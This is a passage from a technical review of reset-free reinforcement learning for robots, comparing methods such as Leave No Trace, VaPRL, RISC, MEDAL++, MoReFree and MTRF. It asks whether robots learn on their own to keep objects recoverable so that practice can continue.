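Sharma and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, EARL, covers a wider range of robots. Before the main comparison, they trained the running cheetah and a simulated fish with resets as rare as one every 200,000 steps, and both got worse. Cutting the chain of value estimates helped the cheetah recover, but not the fish, which had to swim to a target. Their explanation is that a cheetah can improve its stride by running on, but a fish that has reached its target has to leave before it can practise getting there again.

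The main comparison used six simulated robot tasks, again with rare resets. The scores below are averages over five runs, with each final policy tested from a fresh start. The first three rows are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The other rows use each task's own reward scale, where higher is better.

| Task | Task reward only | With a policy that returns to the start | With a novelty-seeking policy | Task reward only, frequent resets |
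|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a coaster | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Close a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Operate a kitchen | −2,705 | −2,733 | −2,639 | 1,204 |
| Pick up a light bulb | −239 | −242 | 729 | 2,029 |
| Walk to places in a pen | −1,041 | −986 | −186 | −42 |

The task-only learner scored zero on both the door and the peg, probably for different reasons. During practice it had the door shut more than a third of the time, but it had the peg in place on fewer than one step in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues attribute the learner's relatively good training scores to its incentive to stay at the goal. That explanation is plausible for the door, but it can't apply to the peg, because the robot almost never got the peg in.

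The two failures need different remedies. A robot resting at its goal needs an incentive to leave, and almost any second reward will provide one. A trapped robot already has an incentive to leave, or would if it had ever earned any reward, but it also needs a way out. In the gridworld corner, a way out exists but the agent hasn't learned it, while a robot whose object is on the floor may have no way to recover.

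Adding a return policy doesn't reliably free a stuck robot, as the peg and kitchen rows show. Sharma and colleagues mapped where the robots with a return policy spent their time. The gripper in the mug task drifted towards the corners of the table, the peg stayed near the box it was supposed to go into, and the walking robot could wander far from its targets.

### Whether exploration or a longer horizon would be enough

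All these learners explored crudely, and most discounted future rewards fairly steeply. Learners that explored better and gave more weight to future rewards might protect their ability to keep practising without needing a second controller.

A longer horizon doesn't give the robot a reason to drop the ball from its cup and practise catching it again. At a discount factor of 0.9999, holding the ball is worth 10,000 points and dropping it for 20 steps loses about 20 of them, so holding it still scores higher. Practice would raise the expected reward only if the robot might later lose the ball by accident and would then catch it faster for having practised. The usual value functions don't include that benefit, because they estimate the reward from following the current policy, or the best one, and treat that policy as fixed. An agent that also predicted its own improvement might find a deliberate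 drop worthwhile, but none of the learners in these experiments made that prediction.

A long horizon also doesn't help an agent that has never made a salad, because a reward it has never received adds nothing to its value estimates at any discount factor. A long horizon should matter most when the robot is already earning reward and could lose its object. The difficulty in that case is practical, because long chains of value estimates are hard to learn, as the cheetah example showed.

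Exploration is a better way to deal with getting stuck. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that policies were, overall, significantly better when the simulator reset the robot at random about once every 1,000 steps than when it never did. One simulated humanoid, meant to stand up, stayed in a small region of possible postures for a long time, which the study attributes to insufficient exploration. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) looks for ways to recover the performance lost without resets by improving exploration, without adding a reset policy. The problem therefore persisted years after EARL, and researchers still considered exploration a promising way to address it.

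In 2020, Co-Reyes and colleagues gave their static, reset-free agent a novelty bonus based on the same measure as the perturbation controller's, but it still struggled with the factory task. Where a novelty bonus does get a robot to leave its goal, the designers have rewarded it for leaving. That may be good engineering, but leaving isn't a subgoal that arose from the task.

Curiosity also gives a robot no reason to be careful. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) simulates a small vehicle that has to get past a sink whose pull is stronger than the vehicle's motor. With the sink at its largest, nearly all test runs of Zhu and colleagues' method ended inside it. With the same layout but a pull weaker than the motor, none did. The inescapable pull therefore caused the failures, not the difficulty of steering around an obstacle.

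A plain soft actor-critic learner in the same world more directly tests whether task reward teaches caution. With the sink at a quarter of its full setting, 63% of runs ended inside it and 25% reached the goal. A controller with access to the simulator's information about which states were recoverable avoided the sink and reached the goal every time. Avoiding the sink was therefore possible and would have earned more reward, but the learner still hadn't learned to do so after 20,000 steps. This is roughly what one would expect if a robot that falls in and can't get out has only that one failure to learn from.

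Only MoReFree, Yang and colleagues' method that plans with a learned model of the world, learned to avoid getting stuck in the sink. It fell in while exploring, but its final policy crossed at high speed without getting caught. Because the sink lies on the way to the goal, not getting caught there helps earn the task reward within a single attempt. The result therefore doesn't show that the planner gave any weight to later practice.

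### The same problem in large pretrained models

Wu and colleagues' 2026 experiments with vision-language-action models come closer to testing that. Their program gave the robot a new instruction every 80 steps, so a policy could not keep collecting reward for long by staying at a goal. Their training objective, as written, also sums reward across instructions. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward 80 steps away still counts for 0.45 of an immediate one. Pushing an object off the table during one task should therefore have lowered the policy's total discounted reward through the reward lost in later tasks.

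The policies lost their objects anyway. Part of their poor performance came from the robot's starting pose. Like Telrandhe and Sharma's placing policy, the models did better when each attempt began from a standard pose. A scripted return to that pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset every four tasks and by 10 points with a reset every 32. But the script didn't move the objects, which kept spreading out.

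The incentive may have been too weak to matter. A policy that fails nearly every task has little reward to lose when an object goes out of reach. If so, a robot that becomes competent before resets become rare should take more care to keep objects within reach. Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment for another purpose. They trained SpatialVLA with a reset every four tasks for 600,000 steps, then cut back to one every 32. Its success rate reached 40%, compared with 14% when resets were rare throughout training. Yet after the cutback, success still peaked just after each reset and then fell as objects drifted out of reach. They didn't measure whether the more competent policy lost objects more slowly, which would help test this explanation.

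They also tried a method similar to the perturbation controller, training the policy to move the last object to another valid place as an extra task. The policy learned none of the original tasks, and the extra task was as hard to learn as the others. Because this method rewarded particular placements instead of novelty, its failure doesn't refute the 2020 result. But that result came from experiments with small networks and objects that couldn't move out of the robot's reach.

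When a robot does keep practising, an untidy table helps it learn to handle more varied situations. It would lose some of this benefit if it kept the table perfectly tidy. On Sharma and colleagues' mug task, when the starting positions were spread all over the table, performance fell by 37% for a policy trained with frequent resets and by 2% and 14% for policies trained without them. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for SpatialVLA. With objects touching or overlapping, it succeeded 64% of the time after training with a quarter of the usual resets, compared with 55% after ordinary training.

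## A reset policy that can veto risky actions: Leave No Trace and its successors

In the ball-in-cup experiment, the ball couldn't get away, so the reset policy only had to bring it back under the cup. Many tasks involve objects that can get away, and for these *Leave no Trace* also uses the reset policy to check every action the forward policy proposes. If the reset policy predicts that it couldn't recover from an action, the robot doesn't carry it out.

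A robot trained this way does protect its ability to keep practising. The source of this protection is unusually easy to identify because the designers built each part of it separately.

### How the veto works

In Leave No Trace, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues give the forward policy the task reward and the reset policy a reward that is high in states where attempts normally start. When an arm has to push a puck, for example, the forward reward depends on the puck's distance from the goal, and the reset reward depends on its distance from the starting point. Both policies control the same joints, and the learning method lets them share experience.

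1. In the current state s, the forward policy proposes an action a.
2. The program looks up Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's estimate of the reward it would collect if the robot took this action and the reset policy then took over.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, Q_min, the robot carries out the action and the forward policy learns from the result. The program then returns to step 1.
4. If the estimate is below Q_min, the robot doesn't carry out the action. The forward policy's turn ends at once, in what the paper calls an early abort.
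5. The reset policy takes over, either after an early abort or because the forward policy's time has run out, and tries to reach a starting state.
6. If the reset policy has failed in each of its last N turns, the program asks for a manual reset.

If the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability that the reset will succeed, ignoring discounting. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of a successful reset. In the larger simulated tasks, the robot earned a reset reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total could approach 100, and the usual threshold was 10.

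A single network can be badly wrong about states the robot has never visited, where a veto matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks with different random starting weights. The program can veto an action when all the estimates fall below the threshold, when their average does, or when any one of them does. In a grid world, only the first and most permissive rule let the agent explore efficiently. In the larger tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but with only one network the robot failed to learn to push the puck and still needed many manual resets.

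The veto is based on the idea that a robot is safe if it does only what it can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a stricter version in 2012, based on ergodicity. As Eysenbach and colleagues describe it, an action is safe if the robot could still reach every other state after taking it. Pushing a puck across a table passes this test, but pushing it off the edge fails. A welding robot could never weld under this rule, because it couldn't separate the parts again.

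*Leave no Trace* requires only that the robot can get back to the start. If the robot can reach everywhere from the start, this is equivalent to requiring that it can still go anywhere, since it can return to the start first. But Q_reset estimates only what the current reset policy can do, so early in training the program may veto a harmless action because the reset policy hasn't learned the way back yet. The permitted region grows as the reset policy improves.

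### Two goals that pay the same

One of the grid worlds separates the contributions of the two policies. The agent earns 1 point for reaching either of two goal squares, one of which is a trap that it can't leave without a manual reset. The forward policy isn't trained to favour either square, because its reward is the same for both and doesn't depend on whether the agent can get out again.

The veto, not the forward policy, kept the agent out of the trap. Early aborts piled up on the square next to it because the forward policy kept selecting the move into the trap and the program kept blocking it. The counts cover all of training, so they don't rule out that the forward policy selected that move less often towards the end.

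In the grid-world experiments, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78%, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. On the pusher, the robot eventually earned the same reward as an ordinary learner with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. The "cliff cheetah", a two-legged runner on a 14-metre track that ends in a drop, needed about a tenth as many manual resets as an ordinary learner and earned a substantially higher reward. An ordinary learner spends much of its time at the bottom of the cliff, waiting to be reset.

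All of these results come from simulations. For the larger tasks, each figure is the median of only those runs, out of five, that solved the task. This could make a method that sometimes fails look better than it is, though most experiments had no failed runs.

Some of the reduction in manual resets came from allowing more reset attempts, not from the veto. With one attempt allowed before calling for help, the pusher used 64% fewer manual resets than the usual approach. Allowing four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by less than 25%. The threshold experiments isolate the veto's effect better. Lowering the threshold, which weakens the veto, increased the number of manual resets on both the pusher and the cheetah.

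The protection therefore depends on an assigned reset reward, which gives Q_reset something to estimate, and a filter, which acts on that estimate while the forward policy is in control. The designers did not have to list the dangerous places. They rewarded the reset policy for being near the start, and it learned from experience that the start is hard to reach from the bottom of a cliff. The system worked out for itself what to avoid, but its designers gave it the goal of getting back.

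Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot must still have accidents before it can learn to avoid them. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest penalizing some resets more than others, which is similar to the side-effect penalties that other researchers have studied.

### Whether the forward policy learns to avoid the veto

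The forward policy is rewarded only for the task, so if it learned to avoid vetoed actions on its own, that would be much closer to a subgoal nobody assigned. It might learn this because an early abort ends its turn, and if it hasn't finished the task by then, it misses the reward it would have earned.

*Automating Reinforcement Learning with Example-based Resets* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a close successor to *Leave no Trace*. Its reset agent learns from examples of starting states instead of a hand-written reward, and it estimates the discounted probability of getting back to the start. If getting back takes T steps, the estimate is γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the usual threshold of 0.1 blocks any action that would leave the robot more than about 229 steps from the start. The forward agent is "not directly penalized for triggering resets", but an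 attempt that ends early without success has a low value, so Kim, Park and colleagues expect the agent to learn to do the task without triggering them.

They tested this on a real robot arm, which had to carry a cup holding a top-heavy stick to a point 40 centimetres away. Spilling the stick was irreversible. The forward reward depended only on the gripper's position, so preventing spills was left entirely to the reset agent. The forward agent's reward dipped at first, while the reset agent often interrupted it, and then gradually rose. Spills levelled off after 80 minutes of training and 644 attempts.

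Kim and colleagues attribute the recovery to the forward agent learning to reach its goal without triggering resets. That may be right, but the reset agent was also learning, and it interrupts less as it gets better at returning. The reward could therefore have recovered even if the forward agent had learned nothing about caution. Running the trained forward policy with the veto switched off and counting the spills would separate these explanations. The training curves can't separate them because they come from the two agents working together.

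Results from the simulated cliff tasks in Leave No Trace suggest that the forward agent doesn't become very careful. The number of manual resets mostly levelled off in the tasks without irreversible states, but not in the two cliff tasks. The forward agent earned reward for moving forward, so it kept moving towards the edge, and it sometimes fell when the veto failed to stop it. A policy that loses reward when it is interrupted can gain by staying away from danger or by finding dangerous actions that the reset agent wrongly approves. Both would reduce the number of vetoes, but only the first would protect the robot.

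A strict veto can leave a robot almost no time to practise its task. For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran the *Leave no Trace* algorithm with a reset reward of just 0 or 1, which made the reset policy hard to train. On a simulated walker, the forward policy then got only 0.1% of the steps and earned no reward. Resets succeeded 94.9% of the time, mostly because the robot had hardly moved, so a high reset success rate doesn't show that a robot is practising its task.

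Vetoes also limit the forward policy's training data, because the robot never carries out a vetoed action and so never records what would have happened. In the grid world with two goals, the agent must sometimes have entered the trap before the reset policy learned about it, and the forward policy earned its point each time. The later vetoes add no data showing that the trap turns out badly, so the forward policy's estimate of that move's value could stay high throughout training.

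What the forward policy learns from an interruption depends on how the program scores it. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, analyse two ways to score a handover from one controller to the other. The program can treat the handover as the end of the attempt, with no reward to come, or it can add the estimated value of the last state, as though the same controller had carried on.

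Suppose a robot is earning 1 point per step at γ = 0.99 when its turn ends. Its last step is worth 1 point under the first rule and 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100 points, under the second. If the handover was a veto, the first rule gives very low values to the states just before it, so the forward policy has a strong reason to avoid them. The second rule removes almost all of that reason, because it estimates their value as if the turn had continued.

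Patil and colleagues recommend the second rule, since the first makes the forward policy's values depend on what the reset policy does and on when the program switches. In their experiments, removing the second rule from their method caused a significant drop in performance. This way of scoring handovers therefore helps robots learn their tasks and also gives them the least reason to avoid a veto. Under the first rule, the robot would learn to avoid losing control, which resembles protecting its objects only as long as the veto is accurate.

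Researchers have faced much the same question with safety filters, which replace a policy's dangerous actions with safe ones, usually without ending its turn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. It also proves that a policy trained and used with the same filter can eventually do as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This makes sense because a policy earns nothing extra by proposing a safe movement itself if the filter would substitute that movement anyway.

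The problem is worse with algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), these algorithms have to store the action the policy proposed, even when the robot carried out a different one, so their training data pair dangerous proposals with harmless results. The paper warns that an agent may come to depend on its safety filter and do poorly without it.

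A policy can learn to avoid interruptions when they put it at enough of a disadvantage. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots compete in a "touchdown game", and each policy trains with a safety filter that can override its actions. The policy learns tactics that avoid needless overrides, which makes it harder for an opponent to exploit. The filter is still on when the robots play.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) comes closest to testing the removal of such a filter, which it calls a shield. When the experimenters suddenly switch the shield off, the agent "remembers some good decisions" but still has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. They therefore fade the shield out, applying it with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent begins to receive the penalties the shield had prevented. *Interleaved Projected Gradient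 Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the filter's safety guarantee doesn't apply to the unfiltered policy, so the filter has to stay.

None of this establishes what the forward policy in *Leave no Trace* would do without its veto, because a veto that ends a turn loses the policy more reward than one that corrects a movement. The policy would most likely have learned some caution in situations where interruptions happened to lose it a lot of reward, but not enough to replace the veto.

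### Choosing where to practise from

Later methods mostly dropped the veto and worked on the resets themselves. If a reset policy always returns the robot to the same start, every attempt is equally hard, and a robot that has never succeeded from there may keep failing. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VaPRL, a method that starts the robot closer to the goal and moves the starting point back towards the original one as the robot improves. VaPRL uses a single policy, which takes a goal as input and is rewarded for reaching it.

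Before each attempt at the task goal g, a rule picks a starting point:

C(g) = the state closest to the usual start, among states s with V(s, g) ≥ ε

V(s, g) is the policy's estimated value when it starts from s and heads towards g, and ε is a fixed threshold. The rule picks the hardest starting state from which the robot still has a reasonable chance of reaching g. If no state qualifies, it picks the one with the highest value. A robot learning to close a door practises first with the door nearly shut, and later with it further open. The candidate states come from human demonstrations or the robot's own past experience.

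In three simulated tasks, VaPRL needed fewer than 20 resets in total, 500 times fewer than ordinary training for closing a door and 1,000 times fewer for moving a mug and for lifting a three-pronged object with a robot hand. It did as well on the door as a learner with frequent resets, and better on the mug. On the hand task, the hardest of the three, it performed 2.5 times as well as the next best reset-free method. VaPRL's chosen starting points also produced better learning than the alternatives in a separate experiment where the simulator placed the robot directly at them, so the choice of starting points helped apart from any saving in resets.

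A robot trained with VaPRL repeatedly returns to useful practice positions because VaPRL sets them as goals and rewards the robot for reaching them. The robot also has no protection against losing things. Sharma and colleagues restrict the method to environments where the robot can't get stuck, and suggest adding walls where it can.

Patil and colleagues study the related question of when the robot should switch between the forward and reset policies. Most methods switch after a fixed number of steps. Their method, RISC, also switches when the robot is confident of reaching its current goal, because it would learn little from repeating a route it already knows. Confidence is again γᵗ, where t is the number of steps the policy needs to reach the goal. RISC waits for a minimum number of steps, applies the confidence rule to only some trips and makes switching more likely as a trip gets longer.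 If confidence alone set the chance of switching at each step, even a value of 0.1 would end a trip after ten steps on average.

RISC's switching rule is almost the reverse of the veto. *Leave no Trace* turns the robot back when confidence that it can return to the start is low, while RISC turns it back when confidence that it can reach its goal is high, so the robot spends more time in unfamiliar places. On four EARL tasks, RISC had the best overall score of any reset-free method. It matched or beat training with frequent resets on the door and peg tasks, where a plain return policy had scored zero in the 2021 benchmark. Part of the improvement came from how RISC scores handovers, and removing early switching lowered performance only modestly. The four tasks contain no irreversible states, and Patil and colleagues warn that RISC may be poorly suited to tasks that do, because it explores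 more aggressively.

### Ten to thirty hours on a real arm

The simulated methods rely on a program to score the robot's performance. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained a real arm from camera images without such a program. Their system, MEDAL++, starts from 50 human demonstrations of a task and 50 of undoing it.

The rewards come from two classifiers, networks trained to tell one set of images from another. The forward policy earns more reward when the scene looks more like the final moments of the demonstrations. The backward policy, which undoes the task, earns more when the scene looks more like the earlier moments. Those earlier moments cover many positions, so the backward policy leaves the forward policy with a range of useful starting points. The program switches between the two policies after a fixed number of steps.

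The arm practised each task for 10 to 30 hours. The table compares its success rates over 50 trials with those of a policy that only imitated the forward demonstrations.

| Task | Imitation only | After practice with MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube from familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube from unfamiliar positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
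| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Both methods' results come from the best of several saved versions, so they are probably a little high. The comparison also doesn't show how much the backward policy contributed, because the imitating policy had neither the 50 demonstrations of undoing the task nor any practice. But the gain on cubes in unfamiliar positions is what we would expect if undoing the task had scattered the cube more widely than the demonstrations did.

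People still helped the "self-improving" robot. They reset the scene during the first half hour to give it varied data, then about once an hour on average, although they sometimes left it alone for several hours. Sharma and colleagues say that the robot could get stuck even in states it was physically able to leave, because it explored poorly. Repeated practice with a backward policy hadn't taught the arm to reliably avoid such states.

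The robot learned to try again after a failure. The imitating policy often missed the cloth and then made the hanging motion anyway. After practice, the arm went back for a second grasp, and with the peg it kept trying until the peg went in. This is a form of maintenance behaviour, and nobody wrote a rule for it. But each new grasp brings the arm closer to the picture that earns reward in the current attempt, whether or not any practice follows. A robot with a person resetting the scene every time would therefore have the same reason to learn it.

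### A world model with start states among its goals

The agent in MoReFree, Yang and colleagues' method, comes closest to appearing to tidy up because it wants to. It trains its policies on experience generated by its learned model of the world, and needs no demonstrations or task reward from the environment. In two of the simulated tasks, an arm had to push or lift a block on a walled table, and the block tended to end up against the walls or in the corners. The agent learned to bring it back to the middle.

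It did this because its designers had put the middle of the table on its list of goals. The agent has one policy for reaching goals, which earns more reward when it estimates that fewer steps remain, and another for exploring, which earns reward where the world model's predictions are uncertain. In a fifth of its practice rounds, the agent picks a task goal and a starting state and goes to one and then the other, exploring for a while after each. In the remaining rounds, the goals are places likely to provide new information. Training inside the world model follows the same proportions, with goals that are 10% starting states, 10% task goals and 80% states drawn at random from past experience.

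Yang and colleagues compared MoReFree with a version of the same agent that was never deliberately given starting states or task goals. Both beat the earlier reset-free methods on seven of eight simulated tasks. The exception was the door task, possibly because the door's movements are hard for the model to predict. The two versions did about equally well on the five easier tasks, but on the three hardest, MoReFree scored 45% higher on pushing, 13% higher on lifting and 36% higher with a four-legged robot crossing a room. In the larger spaces of these three tasks, it also collected 1.3 to 5 times as much experience in the regions that mattered for the task.

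This is a rough removal test with a fairly clear result. When the designers took away the assigned goals, the agent spent less time where practice was useful, at least where it had room to wander off. It didn't compensate by working out that a block in the middle of the table would be better to practise with. In the smaller spaces it didn't need to, because an agent rewarded for exploring will pass through the middle of a small table anyway.

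However, the comparison removed the starting states and the task goals together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the instruction to go back. Removing the goals only from the real practice rounds, or only from the imagined training, also hurt performance. A robot told to go back to the start must already know how, and what it learns about the start depends on going there. Giving the robot only starting states and task goals also hurt performance, because it no longer explored enough to find its way around.

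The blocks in these experiments couldn't fall off the table. In the easier versions the simulator limited where the block could go, and in the harder ones Yang and colleagues put physical walls around the table. MoReFree's agent could therefore always correct its mistakes by fetching the block, and during training it never experienced a loss it couldn't repair.

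## Tasks that restore one another: a robot hand and walking robots

A robot hand that drops its object has to bring it within reach, grasp it, lift it and turn its palm up with the object inside before it can try again. A single reset policy would have to learn all of this at once. Gupta and colleagues instead made each step a separate task and trained the robot on all the tasks together, so that success at one sets up an attempt at the next. They call the method MTRF, for multi-task learning for reset-free reinforcement learning. In their view, the robot also learns "behavior that allows it to continue practicing".

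### How the hand recovers a dropped object

The robot is a four-fingered hand with 16 joints, mounted on a six-jointed arm. Its main task is to turn a three-pronged object in its palm to a set angle. Each task has its own policy. At regular intervals, a short program called the task graph checks the object's position and the wrist's angle, then picks the policy that runs next. Gupta and colleagues wrote the graph and the rewards by hand.

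| Task | When the graph picks it | Reward at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Recentre | Object low and more than 10 cm from the centre | Minus 3 points per metre from the centre, minus 1 per metre between hand and object |
| Lift | Object low and near the centre | Minus 1 point per metre from a target height |
| Flip up | Object above 15 cm, palm not yet up | Minus 5 points per radian of wrist error; minus 50 if the object is below 10 cm; plus 10 if the wrist is nearly right and the object is above 10 cm |
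| Turn | Object above 15 cm, palm up | Minus 1 point per radian between the object's angle and its target |

Suppose the object slips out of the palm during a turn and lands 20 cm from the centre of the work area. The turning policy runs until its time is up. The graph then starts the recentring policy, because the object is low and off-centre. If the object is still off-centre when that policy's time runs out, the graph switches to a perturbation task, modelled on Zhu and colleagues' controller for disturbing the scene, and then returns to recentring. Once the object is within 10 cm of the centre, the robot practises lifting. If a lift fails, the robot tries again, or goes back to recentring if the hand has knocked the object away. When the object is more than 15 cm up, the robot practises flipping its wrist, and once the palm faces up, it returns to turning.

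The graph has no branch for an object that the arm can't reach. Every state leads to one of these tasks, and none of the tasks involves calling a person for help.

At first the robot spent most of its time recentring because it couldn't yet do the later tasks. In a simulated basketball-dunking version, the hand first alternated between recentring and perturbation, then added lifting and dunking as it improved.

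### Results, and what people supplied

After about 60 hours without human help, the robot's reported success rate at turning the object was 70%, but the paper defines success inconsistently. In the main text, success depends on how close the object is to its target angle, while in an appendix any attempt succeeds if it reaches a point where the object is in the hand and the palm faces up. If the appendix is right, the 70% measures how often the robot picked up and held the object, and its success rate at turning it could be much lower.

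In a second set of tasks, the hand picked up a pipe and pushed it into a hose fitting on the wall, reaching 60% success after about 25 hours. The set includes a removal task, which rewards the robot for bringing the pipe back towards the centre. Without this task, the insertion policy would earn its best reward by leaving the pipe in the fitting, like the learner that kept its ball in the cup.

People supplied a good deal besides the rewards and the graphs. They chose the tasks so that successfully finishing one would leave the robot in a valid state to start the next. For lifting, a script positioned the arm and the robot learned only the finger movements. For insertion, the designers froze the fingers and the robot learned only to move the arm. Gupta and colleagues describe the training as free of "special instrumentation", which is an overstatement because the robot depended on a motion-capture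 system to track the object.

The simulated experiments compared MTRF with learners that had only the main task's reward, a separate reset policy or a perturbation controller. On the basketball task and a task of inserting a lightbulb into a lamp, the other methods never reached the later stages. A reward for dunking was therefore not enough for the robot to learn recentring and lifting by itself, at least in the training time it had. But these comparisons removed the intermediate rewards and the graph together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

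### Whether any policy gets credit for the next attempt

The claim about continued practice is true of the machine as a whole. The robot learned to fetch its object, and fetching it let practice continue. Whether the robot learned to do this *because* it lets practice continue is less clear, and depends on what each policy gets credit for.

Each policy has its own Q-function and trains only on data from its own turns. For the turning policy, the estimate works roughly like this:

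Q_turn(now) = r_turn + γ × Q_turn(next step)

Both terms on the right count only the turning reward. If the object falls, the robot may spend many steps recentring, lifting and flipping it, but those steps go into the other policies' data, with those policies' rewards. The turning policy's estimate leaves these steps out, so the policy gets no credit for avoiding them.

The turning policy still has some incentive to hold on to the object, because it can't easily correct the angle of an object lying on the table. If the object lands 90 degrees off target, the policy loses about 1.6 points on every remaining step of its turn. But a robot with an attendant would have the same incentive. The incentive also disappears if the object lands at the right angle, since the turning reward doesn't depend on height.

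For the other policies, the designers rewarded the maintenance behaviour directly. The recentring policy gets the most reward when the object is exactly where lifting begins, and the flipping policy loses 50 points for every step the object is on the table. The network of tasks works because each policy is rewarded for reaching a good starting point for the next task, so no policy has to take the next task into account.

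In this arrangement, the lifting policy could learn a grip that raises the object but makes it impossible to flip. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Dexterity*, addressed this problem in a robot hand that builds with toy bricks. The hand searches a box for the right brick, orients it, grasps it and inserts it. Its grasping reward depends only on whether the brick has left the ground, so they trained a network to predict, from the last ten steps of one task, how much reward the next policy would collect. They added that prediction to the earlier policy's reward, starting with the second-to-last task and working backwards, and found that this helped the hand complete the whole sequence.

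The hand learned how to hold a brick so that it would fit, without being told, from an assigned reward for leaving the next policy in a good position. Similarly, in *Leave no Trace* the designers assigned the goal of returning to the start, and the robot learned which places to avoid. Chen and colleagues also used the predictions to choose the next task, instead of following a fixed order. The robot runs the task furthest along in the sequence that looks likely to succeed from where it is, and starts again from the beginning if none does.

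### What one value function for all the tasks would change

A more thorough change would be to give all the tasks a single value function. When the graph switched tasks, the estimate would carry on into the next task's rewards:

Q(now, this task) = r_this task + γ × Q(next step, whichever task the graph picks)

Suppose the robot earned 1 point for each completed turn and no other reward, and needed 200 steps to get a dropped object back into its palm. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor Gupta and colleagues used, that delay would multiply the value of all later turns by 0.13, so a drop would lose the robot 87% of its expected reward. A firm grip, a gentle turn and a well-centred object would all gain value because they lead to more turns, which would make them instrumental subgoals in the full sense. But the robot would first have to complete a turn by chance, and with no reward for the earlier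 steps it might never do so, like the agent that never made a salad.

With the rewards in the table, the same change could stop practice. The flipping task gives a 10-point bonus when the wrist is within 0.15 radians of the target, but the graph moves on to turning only when the wrist is within 0.1 radians, and the reward for turning is at most zero. If both thresholds are measured from the same target angle, a robot that held its wrist 0.12 radians off would stay in the flipping task and collect 9.4 points per step indefinitely. It would avoid dropping the object, because the penalty for a drop is 50 points per step, but it would never practise turning. Separate value functions prevent this. The low reward for turning doesn't enter the flipping policy's estimate, so that policy does best with the wrist exactly at the target.

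A shared value function would make the robot take later tasks into account, but the robot could respond by avoiding those tasks. Whether it protected its ability to keep practising would depend on how much reward each task gave.

Training one network on all the tasks doesn't by itself reward one task for making another possible to practise. In *Demonstration-Bootstrapped Autonomous Practicing via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Lynch and colleagues (2022) trained a single policy that takes a goal as input. Their arm practised in a model kitchen with a sliding door, a cabinet and a knob, which gives eight combinations of open and closed. The reward depends only on the current goal, so the policy gets nothing extra when opening the cabinet makes it possible to practise closing it.

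This system, DBAP, builds its graph from human demonstrations instead of needing a hand-written one, by recording which combinations follow one another. Before each attempt, the program works out the shortest path to every combination and picks the one that would bring the robot's visits closest to an even spread. It sets the first step on that path as the next goal. An even spread of practice is thus an assigned objective, implemented by a search procedure outside the learned policy. Later systems use language models to choose the next goal. DBAP also assumes that the arm never gets into an irreversible state, which means that a careless action can't permanently stop it from practising.

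### Walking robots that stay in their area

A walking robot can end its own practice by leaving the practice area or falling over. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, dealt with these two problems separately. They trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, in an area measuring 5 by 2 metres.

The robot, Minitaur, learned to walk forward and backward, with a separate policy for each. Before each attempt, a program checked whether the centre of the practice area was in front of the robot or behind it, and had the robot practise walking in that direction. The reward was the distance covered in the chosen direction, minus a small penalty for jerky movements. This method only works if even a half-trained policy usually moves the robot a little way in the right direction. Minitaur usually managed at least a centimetre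 after 10 to 20 attempts. Alternating between the two tasks wouldn't work, because the robot may learn one direction faster and drift that way.

Scheduling therefore kept the robot in bounds. The policies could hardly have learned to do this, because their inputs were motor angles, tilt readings and recent actions, none of which gave the robot's location. Ha and colleagues also avoided penalizing the policies for nearing the edge. If the robot was close to the boundary and heading out, the program cut the attempt short, but the learner still counted the reward the robot could have earned by continuing. Patil and colleagues recommend the same rule for handovers between controllers. In both cases, it removes the policy's reason to avoid the interruption.

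Even a single value function for both directions would give this robot little incentive to stay near the centre, because at the edge the program switches the task to walking the other way, which yields just as much reward.

Ha and colleagues handled falls differently. They set limits on how far the body could tilt, 15 degrees forward or back and 30 degrees to the side. A second Q-function estimated how well the robot would stay within those limits, and the training procedure adjusted the weight of this estimate relative to the walking reward. When the robot still fell, a hand-designed controller stood it up again. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking.

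On flat ground, Minitaur learned both gaits in about an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two, when the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system without the scheduler needed hundreds of resets. On a foam mattress and on rubber doormats with crevices, Minitaur needed 20 to 30 resets, which the paper attributes largely to the smaller practice areas.

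They then removed each safeguard in simulation. A robot that practised walking in only one direction left the area 10 to 20 times as often. Without the tilt limit, the robot fell more than 100 times during training, compared with about 40 with it. The robot learned some balance from the walking reward alone, because it can't cover much ground after a fall, but the assigned tilt limit prevented most of the falls.

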